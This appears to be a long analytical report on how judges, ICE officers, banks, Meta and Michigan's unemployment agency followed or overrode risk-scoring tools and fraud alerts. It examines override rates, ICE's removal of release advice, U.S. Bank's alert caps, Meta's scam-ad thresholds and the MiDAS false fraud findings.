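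| Setting | Release recommendations overridden | Detention or cash bail recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, four counties | 72% | 16% |

Judges in Utah leaned as strongly toward severity as those in the other two places leaned toward leniency. The tool recommended release without cash bail in 64% of the Utah cases and 65% of the Wisconsin ones, but judges granted it in 24% and 74% respectively, so the tool's overall strictness cannot explain the contrast between the two trials. The cases may have differed, and the procedure did differ, because the Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Seeing the recommendation changed the Utah judges' decisions only modestly. Without it, they imposed cash bail in 80% of the cases where the tool would have recommended release.

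The number of overrides in each direction can give a different impression from the rates. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but it made those recommendations in only 16% of cases. In every 100 cases, judges made about ten harsh overrides and nine lenient ones.

Judges in Dane County made significantly fewer errors about missed court dates and new violent crime than they would have made by always following the tool, whether or not they saw its advice. Their overrides improved on the tool, but seeing its advice did not make them more accurate.

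Raw arrest rates are not enough to determine whether judges' overrides improved prediction in Utah. When judges saw a recommendation to release, 14.8% of the defendants they gave cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 11.8% of those they released. The judges might have picked out slightly riskier people, but cash bail can also keep people in jail, where they cannot be arrested again, and it may change their behavior after release. Imai and colleagues warn against using the raw rates to measure judges' accuracy.

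A risk tool's effects depend heavily on how judges use it, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) emphasize in a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia. In 2011, a new Kentucky policy recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could already see the scores, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the effect of adding a recommendation. She compared bail decisions before and after the change for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, who received the lenient recommendation under the new policy, and those just above it, who didn't. The recommendation increased decisions not to require money bail by 30% to 40% among these borderline cases. Albright suggests that a judge who follows official advice bears less blame if a released defendant reoffends. An earlier version of the paper, Albright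 (2023), reported that judges varied in how closely they followed the advice, and that the policy widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

In sentencing, judges may depart from a risk score for reasons other than improving the prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested other objectives. The tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In the working-paper version, judges were regularly lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. That leniency is a predictive error when measured against later crime, but a judge who considers youth a reason for a lighter sentence may know the risk and accept it.

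### Judges whose overrides help

Bail offers a cleaner test of prediction than sentencing, because the law in the mid-Atlantic city allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offense. But researchers can observe this misconduct only among defendants whom judges release. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using the nearly random assignment of 37,855 cases to 62 judges.

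For each score cutoff, they looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone below the cutoff. This estimates how much misconduct would occur if the algorithm alone decided. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge would not appear less accurate just for releasing more people.

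On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. One judge in ten outperformed the algorithm. These judges overrode it at a similar rate to the other judges, and for similar scores and defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the file, which predict it better. They also overreacted to cases in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. After hearing one, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the skilled judges did. Skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance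 abuse and a defendant's ability to pay, and far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

These explanations are more tentative than the main estimate because only about six judges are in the skilled group. Still, they suggest that to find its best decision-makers, an agency would have to compare their results with the algorithm's, rather than look at the number or direction of their overrides.

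### How general is the upward pattern?

When officers who classify people for supervision override a risk score, they usually raise the person's risk level. Most overrides are upward in the federal system, in Ontario and among youths in Québec, though Guay and Parent's sample is a clear exception. Nearly all of this research comes from the United States and Canada, and much of it concerns a single family of instruments.

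The pattern does not hold across criminal justice. Judges lean toward leniency in some places and severity in others, and the same judges can shift over time. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates changed little.

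A person's role may matter more than the place or the tool. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial services officers prepare the report that the judge reads, and they can recommend overriding the algorithm. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. The judges rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain.

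## What happened when a detention tool recommended release?

Unlike bail judges, who are independent of the police and the jail, ICE officers answer to supervisors in the agency that runs immigration detention and controls the software that advises them. That software, the Risk Classification Assessment, grew out of a 2009 government review of immigration detention. Because this detention is civil, ICE may use it to prevent danger or flight but not to punish. Evans and Koulish (2020) report in *Manipulating Risk* that officials promised more uniform and transparent decisions based on the risk each person posed. Immigrant advocates hoped ICE would detain fewer people. ICE tried the tool in its Baltimore and Washington offices, then introduced it nationally in January 2013.

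### Inputs, recommendations and review

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, reviewed the tool in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (DHS OIG, 2015). Officers asked each person up to 178 questions, adding 15 to 30 minutes to an interview. The questions covered criminal convictions, immigration history, community ties, and vulnerabilities such as serious illness, pregnancy or past torture. The software used the answers and database records to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high.

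The tool then gave one of four outputs, listed in *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021): detain without bond, detain but allow release on payment of a bond, release, or "supervisor to determine". The first is a flag, the third is a clear, and the last is not a recommendation.

An officer recorded whether they agreed with the tool's output, and a supervisor made the final decision. ICE required a written reason for any override. But its training materials told supervisors to override the tool when its advice conflicted with their local office's policy on detention and bond, so an office that already preferred detention could keep its old practice. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE did not show the tool's output to the people it detained or to the immigration judges who later reviewed detention decisions. A judge would not have known that a supervisor had rejected advice to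 release someone.

Officers did not have a choice in every case. The law requires ICE to detain people with certain criminal convictions, many recent arrivals in fast-track removal proceedings, and some people with existing removal orders. Koulish and Evans estimate that nearly 20% of people in ICE custody were eligible for bond. About another 18% were in mandatory detention on criminal grounds, and almost 55% were in an expedited process. An officer who follows advice to detain someone in a mandatory case is obeying the law, whatever he thinks of the tool. Including such cases in override rates therefore makes officers look more reluctant to reject detention advice than they are when they have a choice.

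The tool also wrongly treated some people as subject to mandatory detention. They faced removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders, and Congress had excluded those charges from the mandatory detention law. They had to insist on a hearing before a judge while ICE's own paperwork listed them as ineligible for one.

### Which ratings officers disputed

The Inspector General counted 228,095 decisions between July 2012 and December 2013. Officers overrode the tool in 49,861 of them, or 21.9%. The tool made no recommendation in another 41,971 cases. The override rate rises to about 27% if those cases are excluded, since they gave officers nothing to override.

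Koulish and Calvo obtained records of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. The table shows how often officers recorded dissent under two of those versions, grouped by the tool's rating of the person's danger to the public.

| Version | Dissent from low-risk ratings | Dissent from high-risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (early) | 32.6% | 17.8% |
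| 6.3 (later) | 20.3% | 1.7% |

These figures group cases by the tool's rating, not its recommendation, so they only approximate how often officers overrode the tool in each direction. The tool could rate a person a low danger but still recommend detention because of flight risk, and an officer who disagreed with that recommendation would have been arguing for release.

Hausman sorted decisions by the tool's recommendation and found that ICE officers almost never overrode its advice to detain. He knew of no other setting where decision-makers followed a risk tool's advice to detain so consistently, and he suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain it.

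Officers might also have disputed low ratings more often because those cases differed in some relevant way. Koulish and Calvo tested this with a decomposition, a statistical method that splits the gap between two groups into the part explained by measured differences and the part left unexplained. Under the early version, flight risk, caseload, office and the time remaining until the next election explained 10.2 points of the 14.9-point gap. Under the later version, they explained 8.7 of 18.6 points. Koulish and Calvo attribute the remainder to punitive bias, but it could also include the effect of relevant facts in a person's file that their model left out.

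The timing of dissents is better evidence that attitudes mattered. ICE used version 6.3 from May 2015 until at least the end of October 2016, so changes in the scoring cannot explain changes in officers' behavior during that period. As the 2016 election approached, officers' dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14%. On September 26, 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised stricter immigration enforcement. Dissent from low-risk ratings averaged 26% in the weeks around the announcement, but reached 43.5% on September 27 and 53.1% on September 28. Each of those two figures is probably based on only a hundred or so cases, and the effect soon faded. Still, it seems unlikely that the people arriving on those two days were so much more dangerous than their ratings implied.

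### Changing the scores to reduce overrides

ICE responded to the overrides by changing the tool. In a January 2014 memo, headquarters told field offices that new scoring would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions its staff were already making. One stated aim was to reduce overrides. The new version gave more weight to criminal records, so it rated fewer people as a low danger. Evans and Koulish found that ICE also narrowed the range of cases in which the tool would recommend release or bond, and sent more cases to supervisors without a recommendation.

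Overrides fell to 7.6% of decisions between January and August 2014. ICE told the Inspector General that this suggested the recommendations now fitted its enforcement priorities better. It argued that the tool's main purposes were consistency, transparency and alignment with policy, and that some overrides were desirable because supervisors needed discretion. The Inspector General replied that ICE's measures seemed to test whether officers completed the assessment and whether its advice matched decisions they would have made anyway.

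The reply identifies a weakness in ICE's defense. An override rate can fall because the advice has improved, or because it has moved closer to what officers were already doing, even if nobody's treatment changes. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 70 people out of 100 and releasing 30, and officers accept all the detention recommendations but reject 22 of the release recommendations. The override rate is 22%. If the agency then reprograms the tool to refer 15 of those 22 people to a supervisor, who detains them all, the override rate falls to 7%, but the agency still detains the same 92 people.

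ICE did not use outcomes to evaluate the tool, though only outcomes could have shown whether the officers or the tool had judged people better. It did not calculate how often people absconded after the tool had recommended releasing them, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release. ICE objected that it had never meant the tool to predict judges' rulings, but the tool was supposed to measure flight risk, and absconding tests that directly. Evans and Koulish asked ICE for the data behind its choice of risk factors and weights, but received nothing that showed where they came from. ICE's staff edited the rules by hand, with much the same effect as training a model on its users' overrides.

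A larger revision followed in February 2015, after President Obama announced new enforcement priorities. ICE replaced most of the flight-risk factors, such as a stable home and community ties, with factors drawn from those priorities, including whether a person had entered the country since the start of 2014. Koulish and Calvo argue that the tool could then no longer measure risk, since a recent arrival is not necessarily likely to abscond. In a more lenient change, ICE stopped counting minor traffic offenses, such as driving without a license, toward a person's danger to the public. Previously, two such offenses within five years were enough for a medium rating. But ICE also stopped the tool from recommending bond.

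### The end of release advice

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. More than nine in ten recommendations were then to detain. ICE did not publicize the change, but a spokesman confirmed it to Reuters in 2018, according to a records request by the New York Civil Liberties Union (2018). The spokesman said staff could still override the tool.

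Hausman measured the effect with a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before and after a sudden change. The people ICE arrested in early June should have resembled those it arrested a week or two earlier, so a sharp change in the release rate on June 5 would probably be due to the new software. He found that releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

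The tool's release advice had evidently protected some people from detention, even though officers usually rejected it. If officers had ignored that advice entirely, they would have kept releasing the same people after it was removed, and overrides of detention advice would have risen sharply. Instead, those overrides rose only slightly, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Officers can therefore defer selectively and still be influenced by advice they usually reject, so a high override rate does not show that a recommendation is useless.

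Hausman could not tell which part of the change had this effect, because ICE altered the flight-risk scores as well as the recommendations. His data also lacked demographic information, so he could not tell whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. His comparison would also pick up the effects of anything else that changed on the same day, such as a new instruction to officers. Staff may have taken the new software as a sign of what management wanted, in which case it worked more like an order than advice.

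### New York before and after 2017

The *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), prepared for a lawsuit against ICE, analyzes 20,433 decisions by the agency's New York office over a longer period. In the table, "low-risk" means the tool rated a person low for both danger and flight risk.

| Year | Detained without bond, all cases | Low-risk people | Release recommended | Released | Low-risk people detained without bond |
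|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 151 | 56 | 62 | 44% |
| 2014 | 60% | 331 | 234 | 179 | 35% |
| 2015 | 92% | 124 | 79 | 29 | 76% |
| 2016 | 94% | 113 | 82 | 47 | 58% |
| 2017 | 97% | 244 | 148 | 33 | 85% |
| 2018 | 99% | 163 | 0 | 5 | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 98% | 70 | 0 | 2 | 96% |

Most of the overall rise came in 2015, two years before release advice ended. The office set bond in 559 cases in 2014 but in only one in 2016, after the tool had stopped recommending bond. The software may not account for all of this, because the office decided half as many cases in 2015 as in 2014 and, under the new enforcement priorities, may have been arresting people with more serious records. For low-risk people, the largest lasting change came after June 2017. Mandatory detention does not explain the later figures, since more than half of the people the office detained in 2018 were not subject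 to it.

The yearly counts also set a minimum for the number of overrides. In 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 low-risk people, all before June 6, and the office detained 208 low-risk people without bond. The tool had recommended detention or referral for only 96, so at least 112 of those detained must have had a release recommendation. The New York office therefore rejected at least three-quarters of the release recommendations for low-risk people before ICE removed that recommendation from the tool. By the same reasoning, the office overrode the tool in the other direction in 2013, giving release or bond to at least 29 of the 95 low-risk people whom the tool had recommended detaining.

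From June 2017, the tool referred most low-risk people in New York to a supervisor. In 2018 it referred 144 of them, but the office released only five low-risk people all year. Supervisors must therefore have chosen detention in at least 139 of the referred cases without a recommendation to detain.

### The lawsuit and settlement

The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defense organization, sued ICE in February 2020. They alleged that its New York office had followed a "no-release policy" since 2017. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction the following month, and the parties settled in March 2022. ICE did not admit that the policy had existed.

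The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the office to consider each person's circumstances within 48 hours of arrest, except in emergencies. It covered only people ICE could legally release. Officers had to complete a worksheet for each case, and ICE had to give the plaintiffs' lawyers regular data, including the tool's ratings and whether officers and supervisors agreed with its recommendations.

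The settlement also shows that ICE had not restored release recommendations by 2022. It required the office to tell officers that the tool could recommend only detention or a supervisor's decision, and that release and bond were still always available to the people it covered. ICE remained free to change the tool, but no public record since then shows that the tool can recommend release again.

The reminder had little effect. Between the settlement and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, according to Newsday. In *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back in Effect in New York* (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release and no bonds in the last 14 months of that period. Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that the office had not measurably changed its practices and was violating the settlement. As The Bronx Defenders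 explain in *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, he ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE failed to comply.

New York's experience suggests that the software was not the only obstacle to release. Officers had written instructions allowing them to release people and a form for explaining their reasons, but they still detained almost everyone. No one knows what would have happened if ICE had restored the release recommendation, because the settlement did not change that part of the tool.

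### An audit of releases

The Inspector General returned to the tool in a June 2024 audit, which HSToday summarizes in *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. ICE detained 244,376 people in the 2023 fiscal year and did not complete an assessment for 79,977 of them, or 33%. The New York office assessed everyone, while the Denver office assessed only about a quarter. No office had been responsible for overseeing the tool since January 2017, five months before ICE stopped it from recommending release.

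In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them (3%). The auditors examined a sample of 266 of these overrides and found that staff had not adequately justified 190 (71%).

With the options that the 2022 settlement describes, the tool could not recommend release, so no detention could count as an override, and any audit of overrides would have found only releases. ICE's rule that staff must explain overrides in writing therefore no longer required a reason for any detention.

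To check for unjustified detentions, the auditors would have needed a different sample, such as people with two low ratings whom supervisors had detained after a referral. They could have checked whether those files contained better reasons than the files of people ICE released. HSToday reports no such comparison. The 71% figure shows that ICE documented its releases poorly, but without a comparable figure for detentions, it does not show that staff were more careless about releases than about detentions.

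The tool had rated 11,608 of the released people in the audit a high flight risk, but only 328 a high danger to the public. In the earlier data that Koulish and Evans studied, the tool gave most high flight-risk ratings automatically to people in fast-track removal, even asylum seekers with family in the United States and good reason to attend their hearings. If that was still true in 2022, many of the audit's flight-risk ratings reflected a legal category rather than anything an officer had learned about the person.

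The Inspector General recommended that ICE assign an office to oversee the tool and adopt a formal policy for using it, including how to justify overrides. ICE agreed to both recommendations.

### Detention law since 2025

*Reclassifying 'Applicants for Admission'* (National Immigration Forum) describes changes in the law since 2025 that have left officers fewer cases where the tool's advice could matter. In January 2025, the Laken Riley Act extended mandatory detention to noncitizens arrested for or charged with offenses such as theft and shoplifting, even if prosecutors later drop the charges.

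ICE went much further in a memo of July 8, 2025, declaring that anyone who had entered the country without inspection was still an "applicant for admission", however long ago they had arrived. ICE would detain these people without bond hearings, and they could leave detention during their cases only if the Department of Homeland Security granted discretionary parole. In September 2025, the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, adopted the same reading of the law.

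By January 2026, ICE was holding about 73,000 people, a record. In early February, more than 50,000 of the roughly 68,000 people in detention had no criminal record. They would not necessarily all have received low ratings, since the tool also scores flight risk. But under the new policy, even someone with two low ratings would have no right to a bond hearing.

Most courts have rejected the policy, including nine of the eleven federal appeals courts that have ruled on it. One of the nine covers New York, where people who entered without inspection and were arrested by ICE away from the border can again ask an immigration judge for bond. The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to review the policy and should hear arguments in early 2027. If it strikes the policy down, ICE officers across the country will again have to decide many more of these cases individually, using a tool that could not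 recommend release when ICE last described it publicly.

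## When do institutions act on fraud alerts, and when do they ignore them?

ICE officers followed flags because the agency wanted to detain people. With fraud alerts, whether an institution wants to act depends on whether it gains by acting. A bank that investigates an alert pays the investigator and may lose a customer, while other people bear most of the harm from laundered money. A benefits agency that acts on an alert can recover past payments and collect a penalty. If selective deference follows the institution's interests, banks and advertising platforms should tend to discard alerts, and benefits agencies should tend to accept them. The best-documented cases fit that expectation, but they came to light because something had gone badly wrong, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

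### U.S. Bank's alert caps

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank describes how the bank used a commercial program called Searchspace to look for money laundering. One component, Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account, and generated alerts for the accounts with the highest totals. A set of 22 rules, called Queries, searched for specific signs of suspicious activity. An investigator then examined each alert and decided whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report with the government.

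On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set Security Blanket to generate a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than one for every account above a certain score. It cut that number from a high of 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped alerts from the six Queries that produced the most.

When a bank limits how many alerts it investigates, the score an account needs to trigger an investigation changes with the workload. Suppose 400 accounts score above 80 in a quiet month and 900 do in the next. With a limit of 500, the bank investigates all 400 in the first month but ignores 400 in the second that are as suspicious as those it investigated a month earlier.

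A cap discards the lowest-scoring flags first, which loses fewer warranted cases than discarding flags at random. Two of the bank's other practices lacked that advantage. Under its "90-day rule", an account that had triggered a Query alert could not trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious its activity and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. FinCEN cites a review of just three Queries in 2013, which found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. A review of wire transfers that June found that alerts had named more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

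### Below-threshold testing

From 2007, the bank ran a test that could have shown whether the Query caps were too tight. Staff sampled alerts ranked just below the cutoff, which nobody would normally have investigated. Investigators reviewed them like ordinary alerts, and staff counted how many led to a suspicious activity report. The cutoff was probably reasonable if few did, but if many did, the bank was missing suspicious activity and should have lowered the cutoff, then tested again just below the new one.

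In November 2011, the bank's anti-money-laundering staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year had led to a report. The Justice Department gives a range of 30% to 80%. At 50%, the bank should have reported one of every two discarded alerts that its staff tested.

That rate applies only to alerts near the cutoff, and yields should be lower for alerts further down the ranking. Later checks produced lower figures, but they covered different alerts and counted different things.

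| Check | Number examined | Share found suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own tests of Queries, year to November 2011 | Not stated | 50% on average |
| Consultant's sample of Query accounts from 2013 | 68 accounts | 38% |
| Consultant's sample of Security Blanket accounts | 97 accounts | 22% |
| Later look-back at several monitoring failures | 24,179 alerts | 9% |

The bank's consultant, hired in 2014, counted any account whose activity had no reasonable explanation, a looser standard than the one for filing a report. The samples were also small. If the 68 Query accounts were a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been between 27% and 50%.

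The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if it had kept Security Blanket's limit at 1,000 alerts a month between April 2006 and December 2008, instead of cutting it to 500. The higher limit would have produced at most 16,500 extra alerts, or about 30 for each additional report. A bank could argue that 30 investigations per report is a poor use of its staff, but that argument would be hard to make for the Query alerts just below the cutoff, which needed only two investigations per report.

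In 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the test results should lead the bank to investigate more alerts. Some employees wanted to lower the cutoffs, but the bank kept the caps and ended the testing in April 2012. The Justice Department called the bank's internal explanation a pretext and alleged that the bank ended the testing because it showed a problem the bank was failing to address.

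The bank kept the caps mainly because of staffing. It had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee wrote that the number of alerts they worked was "increasingly based solely on staffing levels". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, had warned it against limiting its monitoring to fit its staffing levels, and managers avoided telling the regulator about the caps. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a draft presentation for the chief executive.

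After regulators intervened, the bank re-examined past transactions, mostly from six-month periods, and filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of these to suppressed alerts. The true total must be higher, because the caps were in place for at least five years.

In February 2018, FinCEN set a $185 million penalty, and the Comptroller's office imposed a $75 million penalty. The bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million and admitted that the bank had willfully failed to run an effective program. FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

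### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns money from an advertisement whether or not it is a scam. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents showing that Meta's automated systems estimated the probability that each advertiser was committing fraud, and that Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. The article appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

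Likely scammers below 95% could keep advertising, but at a higher price. Advertisers on Meta bid in auctions, and from 2024, suspected fraudsters had to pay more to win. Meta called these surcharges "penalty bids". Meta sold fewer scam ads as a result but earned more from each one, which offset some of the lost revenue.

The documents also described a limit on enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Legitimate ads blocked by mistake counted toward that total. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk" alone, according to a 2024 document. The team could have removed only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit.

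Meta treated small and large advertisers differently. According to one document, it would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" could accumulate more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after their introduction showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

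### A high threshold or selective deference?

A 95% threshold for banning advertisers isn't selective deference in itself, because any fraud system will wrongly accuse some honest businesses, and a ban can ruin a company that depends on online advertising. But if the scores are calibrated, a company that refuses to lower the threshold is treating a wrongful ban as 19 times as harmful as letting a fraudster continue. Nine in ten advertisers that score 90% are then fraudsters, and the company lets all of them keep advertising.

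Penalty bids complicate the comparison because Meta used scores below 95% to set prices rather than discarding them. A surcharge is a reasonable response to an uncertain flag if it drives away fraudsters while letting honest advertisers stay. But Meta also collects more from each scam ad that wins an auction. If Stone is right that overall revenue fell slightly, though, Meta did not adopt the surcharges simply to make money from fraud.

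The limit on lost revenue is closer to selective deference, if it worked as the documents suggest. Like U.S. Bank's caps, it made the number of flags the company could act on depend on the cost of acting. Once the team reached the limit, it would have had to leave up an ad that it would have removed a month earlier on the same evidence of fraud.

The difference in strikes is harder to interpret because the documents give counts instead of rates. An advertiser with 500 strikes across a million ads has broken the rules at a far lower rate than one with eight strikes across 20 ads. Letting large advertisers break the rules at a higher rate because they spent more would be selective deference, but the counts alone do not show that Meta did this.

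Evidence from China is stronger. In December 2025, Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported that Meta gave special protection to ads bought through its 11 main Chinese agencies. When its systems flagged one of these ads, it stayed up until a person had reviewed it. Meta called this "mistake prevention" and has given similar protection to posts by prominent users. The review could take days or never happen, and according to one internal Meta document, the delay was long enough for scammers to reach a huge audience. When Horwitz tested an ad without going through one of these agencies, Meta's systems shut it down immediately.

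The same kind of flag therefore led to a different result depending on who had sold the ad. Human review might have corrected mistaken flags, but when overworked reviewers never reached an ad, the effect was the same as clearing it. In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from protected accounts. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled them, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

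### Lawsuits and regulation

The reports led to several lawsuits against Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026) summarizes the county's complaint, which alleges that Meta's systems flag likely scams but that the company charges the scammers a premium instead of stopping them. The county wants restitution, damages, and a court order against unfair business practices, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

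In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over scam ads. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, report that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. That figure shows that Meta acts on many flags, but outsiders can't tell what share without knowing how many ads its systems flagged and left up.

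Meta may have good legal defenses in the United States. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in one case that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Meta has also claimed immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" in a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in ads.

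European law puts more direct duties on large platforms. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against them. Its suggested remedies include verifying advertisers and giving human reviewers enough training and resources to act on scam ads. The announcement does not mention the 95% threshold. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. A fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide annual revenue, which was more than $200 billion in 2025.

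### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

A fraud finding can bring in money for a benefits agency. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud, decide cases and collect what people supposedly owed. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by people accused of fraud, describes each step.

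MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire. It issued a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It did the same to people who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said they had not meant to give false information. The program had no way to determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

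MiDAS then sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice to repay $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. If a person did not appeal within 30 days or pay voluntarily, the system intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish their wages. Many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed.

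In the fully automatic cases, the agency had written the one-way rule into the software, so no human was deferring to the model. Inaction favored the institution both at Meta and in Michigan. A flagged ad from a protected agency stayed up if no one at Meta reviewed it, and the Michigan agency found people guilty if they didn't answer a questionnaire.

Staff took part in some cases. They could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, but they decided whether someone had committed fraud by the same rules as the software, so they could not correct a mistake in those rules. The records could also make it hard to tell whether a person or the software had decided. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log marked the steps as automatic, and they had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and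 1 a.m.

The agency had considered a larger role for its staff. CSG, a consulting company, recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with a proposed decision, but not to agree with it. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, and to offer fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. Under this plan, examiners could have stopped some mistaken accusations, but agreeing with the computer would have been easier.

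### How often Michigan was wrong

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings in stages. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases examined so far. By then, according to Bridge Michigan, the agency had reviewed 22,427 of the computer's 53,633 findings and confirmed fraud in 1,462.

The final review, in August 2017, covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a penalty and the person had not appealed. According to SBAM's *UIA to Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned* (2017), the computer had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts the total number of reversals at about 44,000. These figures imply that the agency reversed roughly 44% of the remaining cases, in which staff had some involvement.

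| Who decided | Cases in final review | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement | about 22,600 | about 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

An interim count agrees with the estimate for staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 such cases, or 47.5%.

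Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, since the reversal rate was about half as high. But the cases may also have differed from the start. For example, staff might have handled those in which an employer had complained or the accused person had replied. Either way, staff involvement was a weak safeguard, because the agency still reversed more than four in ten of these accusations on review.

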